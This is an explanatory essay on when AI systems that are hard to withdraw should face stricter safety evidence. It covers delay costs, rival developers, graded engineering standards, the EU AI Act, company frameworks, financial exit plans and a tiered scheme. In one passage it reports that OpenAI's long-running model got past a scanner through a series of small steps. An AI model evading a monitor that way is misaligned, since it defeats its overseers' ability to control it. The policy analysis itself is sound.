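Gathering stronger evidence takes time. If a hospital group spends two years testing its sepsis tool before relying on it, and the tool turns out to work, some patients it would have saved will have died in the meantime. Someone can therefore accept that embedded AI is hard to remove and still oppose a higher safety standard, because they think the delay would do more harm than the standard would prevent.

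### Lives lost while waiting

Self-driving cars are the best-studied case. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of their simulated futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term, when the difference was often more than half a million lives.

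Proving that a system is safe can also take years. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed no more people per mile than American drivers did. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

These losses fit into an option-value calculation. Let B be the number of lives a sound system saves each year, N the number of years that research would take to show whether the system is sound, and p the chance of a serious hidden defect. Let H be the number of people a defective system would kill before its users finished withdrawing it. Waiting saves more lives on average if

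p × H > (1 − p) × N × B

Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and cars that are 10% safer would do a tenth of the driving. They would save 400 lives a year, so B is 400. With a 5% chance of a defect, waiting one year loses 380 lives on average, so it is worthwhile only if a defect would kill more than 7,600 people. If the research takes five years, a defect would have to kill more than 38,000.

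H is larger when an AI is harder to withdraw. If drivers could take the wheel again the next morning, a defect might kill 1,000 people, and waiting would not be worthwhile. If many adults had never learned to drive and towns had closed their bus routes, the same defect might kill 10,000, and waiting one year would be worthwhile, but waiting five would not. Difficulty of withdrawal therefore justifies waiting longer for evidence, but not indefinitely.

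Kalra and Groves compared average death rates, which don't account for the risk of a fault that affects every car at once. That risk should be included in H, but nobody has a good estimate of it for most kinds of AI.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would cause a great many deaths, which could not be undone.

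Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own, so a loss being irreversible doesn't settle whether to be cautious. He still favours precaution in many cases. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he advises them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. But they have to weigh the option against what is lost by taking it, which in medicine includes patients' lives.

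Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, separates two useful meanings of the word. An irreversible step may remove flexibility, which is the sense behind option value, or it may destroy something unique. Every loss is also irreversible in the trivial sense that time doesn't run backwards.

A death is the same kind of loss whether a faulty tool or a delay causes it, but waiting is easier to reverse. A hospital group that waits can change its mind next month, while one that adopts the tool and cuts its night rounds may need years to restore them. This is a reason to wait when both choices would lead to about the same number of deaths, but a poor one when delay would clearly lead to more.

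Sunstein also recommends special precautions against catastrophes, partly because people underestimate their expected harm. The expected number of deaths is the same whether 100 patients are certain to die or there is a 1% chance of losing 10,000, but losing 10,000 could also overwhelm the hospitals that would have to treat the survivors. That is a reason for extra care before fifty hospital groups rely on one model. Delay could also be catastrophic, however, if AI would have helped to stop a pandemic.

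### Rivals who don't wait

If one developer holds back, others may also carry on without it. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for weakening its own rules in February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had said that the company would pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

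Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It said that the US government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that some of the safeguards stronger models would need, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company. It also said that its tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Slower studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

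Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects this uncertainty to last. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a company that paused alone before it could show the danger would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgement, because declaring a model dangerous would have triggered requirements it couldn't meet. Any strict standard has this problem. If a hospital group would lose its sepsis tool by admitting that withdrawal had become difficult, it has a reason not to admit it.

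The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the commitment had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. They were critical of the change at first, but concluded that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

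Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he says that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and that endorsing the logic of a race makes cooperation harder for everyone. But he credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on it. Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits talks itself into one small risk after another (Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*). By November the criticism had spread well beyond specialists. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a signed statement in which a broad coalition accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

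Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than six to twelve months. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

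A company in a close race can evidently hold back somewhat. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence about why. Six weeks is still much less than a safety standard might require, and Amodei continues to call a general halt infeasible and undesirable. The February policy also keeps two conditions under which Anthropic would delay a highly capable model: if it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards that it had not yet matched.

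### How far the argument from rivalry reaches

Anthropic's argument is about building the most powerful models, and it applies less well to a hospital deciding how much to rely on one. A British hospital group that keeps its night rounds for another year does not give a Chinese laboratory a lead. Armies, and companies in fierce price competition, have more reason to worry that a rival will pull ahead by relying on AI sooner.

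Competition matters more among suppliers of hospital tools. Suppose a careful supplier's tool has a 2% chance of a serious defect and a rival's has a 6% chance. If the careful supplier holds its tool back and more than a third of its customers buy the rival's instead, the expected number of hospitals with a defective tool goes up. One supplier's waiting can therefore make patients less safe. A standard that covers every supplier avoids this, because the rival has to wait too.

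A safety standard cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. Anyone who saved a copy of DeepSeek-R1, for example, can keep running it whatever DeepSeek or any government later decides. Each capable open-weight release therefore limits what other developers can achieve by waiting. If a regulator blocks a well-tested medical tool, a doctor might instead use an untested open model on a laptop.

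But a model that its developer can't recall may be easy for its users to abandon. The doctor could delete the copy in a minute and go back to working unaided, as long as the hospital had kept its earlier procedures. Waiting can still prevent dependence on open models, even though it can't undo their release. The developer can't reverse publishing the weights, so it needs its strongest evidence of safety at that point.

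### The doomed rock climber

A stranger objection is that safety measures could make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With chalk she would climb higher before falling, and the fall might kill her instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be kinder to refuse.

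The three philosophers apply this to AI using four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises hold, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't make the instruments more dangerous.

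Some doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and has to be almost perfect, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the more harm it would do.

The argument applies to embedding if the climber's height represents how much people depend on AI. A good safety record encourages hospitals to rely more on a tool, so the tool's first serious failure may come when they can no longer manage without it. But what people do after a failure matters a great deal.

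Suppose a failure in the first year of use does 1 unit of damage, one in the second year does 2, and so on for ten years. Suppose also that safety measures cut the chance of failure each year from 50% to 10%.

| Expected damage over ten years | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| People stop using the system after its first failure | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| People carry on and depend on it more each year | 27.5 | 5.5 |

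The philosophers' conclusion holds in the first row, even though the safer system has a 35% chance of never failing in the ten years. It is badly wrong in the second, where safety measures prevent four fifths of the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply to a similar objection that the same reasoning applies to every new climb. That reply works if each failure sends the climber back to the ground, but an organisation that depends on AI may repair it and keep climbing.

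An early failure can leave people better off only if they survive it, learn from it and act on what they learn. Surviving is already hard, since Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, although they say other definitions would work. Embedding makes survival harder by removing the fallback, and it also gives people reasons to ignore the lesson. The Post Office went on defending Horizon for years after the first complaints, and more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model four years after researchers published its faults.

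The early failure of OpenAI's long-running model was useful because so little depended on the model that the company could pause it while improving the safeguards. The climber analogy is therefore a better argument for keeping early use contained than for embedding AI early. Unlike chalk, which helps the climber go higher, a rule that delays deep dependence keeps her near the ground.

### Delaying dependence without delaying use

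Much of the cost of waiting comes from keeping people from using AI at all. A country could instead allow self-driving cars but require a licensed driver in each one, and keep its buses running. Suppose this rule puts off some buyers, so that cars without a defect save 350 lives in the first year instead of 400. Suppose it also reduces the deaths from a defect from 10,000 to 1,000. With a 5% chance of a defect, the three policies compare as follows.

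| Policy for the first year | If the cars are sound | If they are defective | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow use but keep the fallback | 350 lives saved | 1,000 lives lost | about 280 saved |
| Allow full dependence | 400 lives saved | 10,000 lives lost | 120 lost |

The middle policy keeps most of the benefit because the cars save lives whether or not the passenger can drive. A hospital group could likewise keep its night rounds and use its sepsis tool as a second check. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and had lost no measurable skill when they stopped using it.

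Other benefits come only from reorganising work around AI, as they did when factories adopted electricity. A hospital group that keeps every night nurse in case the AI is withdrawn saves nothing on wages. If it would have spent those savings on another operating theatre, patients lose out too. Delaying dependence on AI therefore loses the least where AI improves the quality of the work, and the most where its main advantage is replacing labour.

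The distinction also matters less where AI replaces no earlier way of working. A rural clinic that has never had a doctor gives up no fallback when it starts using a diagnostic tool. If the clinic later has to withdraw the tool, its patients may be little worse off than before the tool arrived, unless a nearby hospital has closed because the clinic existed. It would be hard to justify making such a clinic wait for the evidence that a large hospital group should have.

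### Who gains and who pays

Suppliers gain most reliably from early embedding, because a customer who can't easily leave keeps paying. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion and raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A company in that position could profit from speed, and perhaps also from a slowdown that kept its rivals from catching up.

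The hospital group gains from a lower wage bill and, if the tool works, from better care. If the tool fails, the supplier may lose a contract and the group may pay compensation, but patients suffer the injuries. Nurses may already have lost their jobs, and the public may have to pay to train replacements.

Patients also suffer most of the harm from waiting, but these patients are much harder to identify. A family can learn that a faulty tool missed their mother's sepsis, but they will probably never know if she died because the hospital was still testing a good one. The public will therefore blame regulators for deaths caused by faulty tools and not for deaths caused by delay. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious, while suppliers have a reason to be too hasty.

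The two groups of patients may not overlap. Suppose the sepsis tool saves 100 patients under eighty each year, but causes 30 deaths among older patients whom the night nurses would have saved. Averaged over all patients, the tool would save a net 70 lives a year, which would favor adopting it immediately. The hospital group could do better by using the tool on every ward and keeping the night rounds for patients over eighty. It would then give up only part of the wages it had hoped to save.

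## Whether rules can tie readiness to difficulty of withdrawal

A hospital group could decide for itself to keep the night rounds for patients over eighty. To make every hospital weigh that choice, a regulator would need a rule and someone to measure how hard each AI system is to withdraw. Most existing safety rules are stricter when a failure could do more harm. A few also consider whether people could recover from the failure, and these come closest to a stricter test for AI that is hard to withdraw.

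### Grading by whether people can recover

Engineers have graded safety requirements for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment in industry, has four "safety integrity levels". For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Each higher level cuts this limit tenfold, to less than one per 100 million hours at the top level. Engineers can choose a level by considering how bad the harm would be, how often people are in danger, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could get out of the way.

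Carmakers use an adaptation called ISO 26262, under which they rate each dangerous fault on three scales. Severity (S) runs from 1 for lighter injuries to 3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure (E) runs from 1 for driving situations that hardly ever arise to 4 for those that arise on almost every drive. Controllability (C) is 1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm once the fault occurs, 2 if at least 90% could, and 3 if fewer could. The standard combines the three ratings in a table, which is equivalent to adding them up.

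| S + E + C | Required level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D (strictest) |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality control |

Suppose a steering fault could kill and might occur on any drive, so that S and E add up to 7. If almost every driver could keep control of the car, the total is 8 and the carmaker must meet level B. If many drivers couldn't, the total is 10 and the carmaker must meet level D. The possible injuries and the driving situation are the same in both cases, so the standard is stricter in the second only because people are less able to avoid harm. Supporters of a stricter test want to apply the same principle to AI.

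The analogy is imperfect because a driver has a second or two to regain control of one car, while a hospital group might need six months and hundreds of nurses to withdraw an AI system. Carmakers rate controllability during design, assuming typical drivers. If drivers then lose skill because the car does more of the steering, the rating will overstate how well they can regain control. A hospital's rating could become outdated in the same way.

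A graded standard also assumes that engineers can produce the evidence its top grades require. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that engineers can do this for AI. The most critical conventional systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion uses. Testers would need about three billion uses without a failure to be 95% confident of that, so engineers rely on an almost complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a machine-learning model.

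Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and relying on simpler systems that check its behaviour, or on backups of a different kind. They think learning from failures suits new technologies where some failures are acceptable, but not systems that are "too important to fail". If they are right, a regulator who put hard-to-withdraw AI in the top grade today would mostly be requiring checks and backups around the model, because nobody could supply the proof about the model itself.

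### Reversible outcomes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, which include the triage of emergency patients. *Article 7* of the Act lets the European Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within an area the list already covers and is at least as dangerous as the uses already there. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, and several sound like difficulty of withdrawal, including how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, how far the people at risk depend on its outcome because they can't reasonably opt out, and whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". An outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

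However, these criteria concern the outcome of a decision, not society's reliance on the system that made it. An appeal panel can reverse a refused benefit claim in an afternoon, even if the agency that refused it no longer employs anyone who could assess claims without AI. Under Article 7, the claimant's dependence on the decision counts, but the agency's dependence on its software counts only indirectly, through how widely the system is used. A system is also either on the list or not, so an agency's duties don't become stricter as it loses the ability to work without AI.

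The criteria are untried because the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. They were postponed mainly because technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

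The new law is also less strict with established systems than with new ones. If a supplier has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly, and the supplier may go on selling identical copies. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A supplier could sell a triage tool to one private hospital in November 2027 and then sell the same tool to five hundred more. All of them could dismiss their triage nurses without the high-risk rules ever applying to the tool. A test based on difficulty of withdrawal would become stricter as the hospitals came to depend on the tool.

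Another change affects which AI counts as a "safety component" of a product or of critical infrastructure. This now depends on the purpose the supplier intends, and AI meant only for efficiency, automation or convenience does not count. But a grid operator might come to need forecasting software to maintain the power supply, even if the supplier sold it as a way to save money. The supplier's intention at the time of sale is a poor predictor of what customers will depend on ten years later.

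### Irremediable harm in OpenAI's framework

Companies' own rules also refer to irreversibility. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely must plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people either feel it immediately or can't prevent it because no feasible remedy exists. The three areas OpenAI chose are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development.

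In this scheme, irreversibility helps decide which dangers OpenAI tracks, and capability decides how strict the safeguards are. Neither decision depends on how many organisations rely on the model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that people need to prepare less for harms they can deal with afterwards. But he objects that the wording seems to exclude persuasion, which people might be unable to undo or stop once it starts. The wording could also exclude gradual dependence, which is never instantaneous, because at any given moment the hospital still seems able to hire more nurses.

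OpenAI supplemented the framework several times in 2026. In May, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The new document describes the 2025 framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold for severity than in the 2025 framework.

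The 2025 thresholds were first seriously tested in August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had already paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which it was rewriting. OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as the first model rated Critical.

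Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about how risky a system is. OpenAI describes them as an aspiration, because it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The separate safeguards that OpenAI set out in November for research, internal use and public release distinguish contained deployment from wide use. However, a release to a few hobbyists and a release to every hospital in a country both count as public release.

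Astra shows that a threshold fixed in advance can make a company stop work, even when that means a considerable loss, but also that a company may want to rewrite its rules just as its models reach the top threshold. OpenAI's changes so far seem to tighten its rules, but another company's might not. A regulator who tied safety rules to difficulty of withdrawal should expect the same pressure to rewrite them when the AI was already hard to remove.

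### Exit plans in finance

The existing rule closest to the proposal comes from banking. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial companies to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting their business or harming their clients. They must also identify alternatives, write a transition plan and test it. Before signing a contract, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

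DORA applies the same idea to suppliers. European supervisors directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial system, and one criterion is how hard it would be for customers to switch to another supplier. The first list of these companies, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Lawmakers have therefore already tied legal duties to difficulty of leaving. But DORA requires banks to prepare an exit, not to show that a service meets a higher safety standard when it is hard to leave. That makes it closer to the policy of keeping withdrawal easy. A bank's exit plan can also rely on another supplier, so the bank could comply by preparing to replace one AI model with another and never find out whether it could work without AI. The exit rules cover services that a bank buys, not a model it has built for itself,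 although DORA's more general rules on continuity do cover such a model.

DORA is too new to show whether exit plans work, but regulators have longer experience with a similar requirement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States made its largest banks write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. In April 2016, two federal regulators jointly rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, and told them to fix the problems. Regulators can evidently review such plans critically, but it is less certain that anyone will carry them out. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up, but they arranged for UBS to take it over instead. An untested plan can look too dangerous to try in a crisis, which is a good reason for regulators to ask for drills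 as well as written plans.

### An illustrative scheme with three tiers

A regulator could combine these ideas by sorting AI systems according to how long an operator would need to restore acceptable service without AI. The following scheme is an illustration, and no country uses it. The regulator would have to define "acceptable" beforehand, for example as every emergency patient seeing a triage nurse within 15 minutes.

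| Time to restore service without AI | Evidence the operator needs before relying on the system |
|---|---|
| Hours | Ordinary product tests, a named person who can switch the system off, and a successful switch-off drill within the past year |
| Months | All of the above (with a drill that covers part of the service), plus an outside test on the operator's own data, a year of running the AI alongside the old method, and a funded plan for restoring the service |
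| No tested route | All the tests above, plus a safety case that independent experts have reviewed, separate safeguards that don't share the AI's faults, and the regulator's approval for each expansion |

A simple calculation shows how much stricter the higher tiers might need to be. Suppose a defective system injures m people a month, the detection lag is L months, and the operator needs R months to restore the service. If injuries fall steadily to zero during the restoration, the total is

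m × (L + R/2)

Let m be 10 and L be one month, and suppose the regulator will accept an expected 0.4 injuries from hidden defects.

| Tier | R | Injuries if the system is defective | Highest acceptable chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | About 0 | 10 | 4% |
| Months | 6 months | 40 | 1% |
| No tested route | Unknown, assumed to be 24 months | 130 | 0.3% |

If the defect takes a year to find instead of a month, the acceptable chances become 0.33%, 0.27% and 0.17%. The tiers then differ much less, because most of the injuries happen before anyone finds the defect. Every tier would need strong evidence, so relaxing the standard for the hours tier would be a mistake. Sorting systems by how long they take to withdraw is therefore most useful when defects are found quickly.

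### Letters, patients and payments

Suppose a local council uses an AI drafting assistant to write letters. If the council had to withdraw it, staff could start writing the letters themselves the same morning, though a backlog might build up. The assistant so belongs in the hours tier, and working without it for an occasional day would be enough of a drill.

A hospital's AI triage system, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, could belong in any tier. If nurses still rank some patients on every shift, the hospital can go back to relying on nurses within hours. If the hospital has cut its triage nurses and would need six months to train more, the system belongs in the months tier. Before making those cuts, the hospital should have tested the system on its own patients, including those over eighty, and run it alongside the nurses for a year.

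If fifty hospitals use the same system and would compete for the same nurses without it, none has a tested way to withdraw it at the same time as the others, so the regulator would have to classify the shared system as well as each hospital's use of it.

The third case is a bank whose AI checks every payment for fraud before sending it. If the bank handles 10 million payments a day and a person can check 200, it would need 50,000 people to do the work by hand, so its only realistic fallback is other software. If it keeps its old rule-based checks running and up to date, it can restore the service within hours. Even that could be too slow, because under existing international principles for payment systems, critical systems should be working again within two hours of a disruption. If the bank has scrapped the old rules, it has no tested way to restore the service.

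The bank could therefore move from the strictest tier to the most lenient by maintaining its old rules, which would probably cost much less than proving that the AI is sound. The scheme's main attraction is that it rewards operators for making AI easier to withdraw without forcing them to do so where that would be wasteful.

Restoration time can't be the only criterion, though. If the council's staff could no longer write letters themselves, the scheme would require a year of parallel running for a tool whose worst failure might be a badly written letter. ISO 26262 avoids this problem by counting severity as well as controllability, and DORA by limiting its exit rules to critical or important functions. A regulator could likewise apply the tiers only where a defect or an interruption could seriously hurt people.

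### Dependence that nobody approves

A safety standard usually applies when somebody asks for permission, but an organisation can become dependent on AI without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an emergency department has 40 nurses who can triage patients unaided and would need 24 to manage without its AI. Five leave each year, and their replacements learn only to follow the system's rankings. After four years, only 20 nurses can triage unaided, which is too few to manage without the AI. The department has therefore moved into a higher tier, although the AI hasn't changed and no manager has approved the move.

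Analysts can also miss dependence by looking only at the AI and its direct users. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that abilities such as natural language can embed AI more deeply in its surroundings than anyone expects or notices. They cite a study in which analysts took a wider view of a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and found previously unrecognised hazards.

Some steps towards dependence are deliberate decisions, such as a hospital ending its night rounds or abolishing a post, or a bank deleting its old rules. A regulator could require the operator to meet the higher tier's conditions before taking such a step. An organisation can also lose the ability to work without the system without anyone deciding to give it up. To catch this, operators could report each year how many people can still do the work and when they last proved it in a drill. If the last successful drill was more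 than a year ago, the system would move automatically to the strictest tier.

Even so, the regulator may not discover that a system has moved into a higher tier until it is too embedded to remove safely. Ordering the hospital to switch it off could harm patients. The regulator could instead forbid further cuts to the fallback, set a deadline for rebuilding it, and require closer monitoring in the meantime. But if operators face no other consequences, one might gain by becoming dependent on a system quickly and asking the regulator to excuse it later. The regulator would need penalties that fall on the company or its managers without interrupting the service.

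None of this helps much with dependence outside organisations. If millions of people stop learning how to find their way around a city, or come to rely on a chatbot for company, no operator can run a drill for them. The regulator could place duties on the supplier, such as giving notice before withdrawing a model, but it could hardly ask each user to keep a fallback.

### Claims and drills

Operators would also have reasons to mislead the regulator. A hospital that wants approval will be tempted to say that it could be working without its AI within hours. If the regulator later orders it to remove the system, it will have a strong incentive to say that removal would take a year and lead to deaths. Honest estimates can also be wrong. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude much faster than one contractor had predicted.

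The regulator could use these opposite temptations to check the hospital's claims. It could record the hospital's first estimate and require it, as a condition of approval, to accept a small drill at short notice. A hospital that had exaggerated its fallback would risk being caught, and one that later exaggerated how hard the AI would be to remove would have to explain its earlier figure. But drills should not be so punitive that managers learn to stage them, for example by always scheduling their best nurses for drill night to make sure the hospital passes.

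Even if everyone were honest, readiness would still be hard to measure. According to the guidance in ISO 26262, if 20 drivers all cope with a simulated fault, a carmaker can be 95% confident only that at least 85% of drivers would. To show that 99% would cope, it would need about 300 drivers without a single failure. A hospital that has passed 20 drills could still fail about one real switch-off in seven, and at one drill a month it would take 25 years to reach 300. Drills on quiet nights also reveal little about how it would cope in a winter epidemic. A regulator can probably tell whether a fallback works within hours or doesn't exist, but a rule that depends on the difference between four months and six would be unwise.

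### Capability and autonomy as rival yardsticks

Regulators might prefer something easier to measure, such as the amount of computing used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose a risk to society as a whole, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) calls thresholds like this arbitrary and unsuitable for AI agents. Agents can gain much of their ability from the computing they do while working on a task. This computing is hard to count because agents can save results from one session for use in another, or share the work with other agents.

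Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement. Developers can find and remove single actions that are harmful, and a combination of two or three is not much riskier. But nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. In the simplest version of the proposal, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, an agent may take T. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 would then take 990 rounds of experience, so Osogami also suggests allowing sequences that closely resemble ones with a good record. A limit on actions is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on knowing everything the agent has affected, because an agent can log its own actions. OpenAI's long-running model got past a scanner through a series of small steps, which supports the worry about long sequences.

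Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, not with harms such as hospitals losing their night nurses. Judging a system by one kind of harm can lead to a very different conclusion than judging it by the other.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Time to restore service without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant built on a leading model | High | Low | Hours |
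| OpenAI's long-running model during internal testing | High | High | Hours |
| Sepsis tool after the night rounds have ended | Low | Low | Months |
| Payment checks after the bank has scrapped its old rules | Low | High | No tested route |

The sepsis tool only raises alerts, one at a time, and a nurse decides what to do about each, so a rule based on capability or autonomy would barely cover it. A rule based only on restoration time would likewise barely cover OpenAI's long-running model, because nothing depended on it, even though it could have done serious damage before anyone stopped it.

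Capability and autonomy mostly indicate how much harm a system could do before people find the fault, and difficulty of withdrawal affects how much more harm follows, so these measures are better used together than as alternatives. A developer can test a model's capability before release and limit its autonomy by design, but an operator can learn how long restoration takes only later, where the system is in use. High autonomy may also give an early warning of dependence, because staff get less practice when an AI takes more steps alone.

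### Assessing AI as infrastructure

A proposal from October 2026 would start earlier, before any hospital has something to withdraw. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that checking whether individual systems are safe, accurate and fair is necessary but no longer enough. AI becomes infrastructure when other people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and would face serious disruption if it were replaced. Herrera thinks regulators should then also assess dependency, lock-in, concentration of supply and how easily users could switch to something else.

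Herrera describes a chain in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI capabilities possible, and capabilities may or may not produce economic value. These steps can happen at different speeds. For example, investors might pay for data centres long before anyone knows whether the AI will earn the money back, and regulators might respond only once the arrangement is hard to change. Herrera therefore wants governance to begin with decisions about money and infrastructure, before deployment.

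This partly solves the problem of dependence that nobody approves. A government that plans to fund a national AI platform for hospitals has to approve the budget before the first hospital connects. It could make the money conditional on a tested way of working without the platform, when keeping one would still be cheap. If five hundred hospitals each bought AI separately, there would be no single approval to attach that requirement to.

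But Herrera's framework is conceptual. It includes no thresholds or tests on data, and Herrera presents its claims as ideas for later research to measure. Assessing infrastructure so early also faces Collingridge's dilemma, because officials approving a budget in 2027 can't know which hospitals will have stopped training nurses by 2035. They could still pay for the annual drills and specify in the contract who must act when a drill fails.
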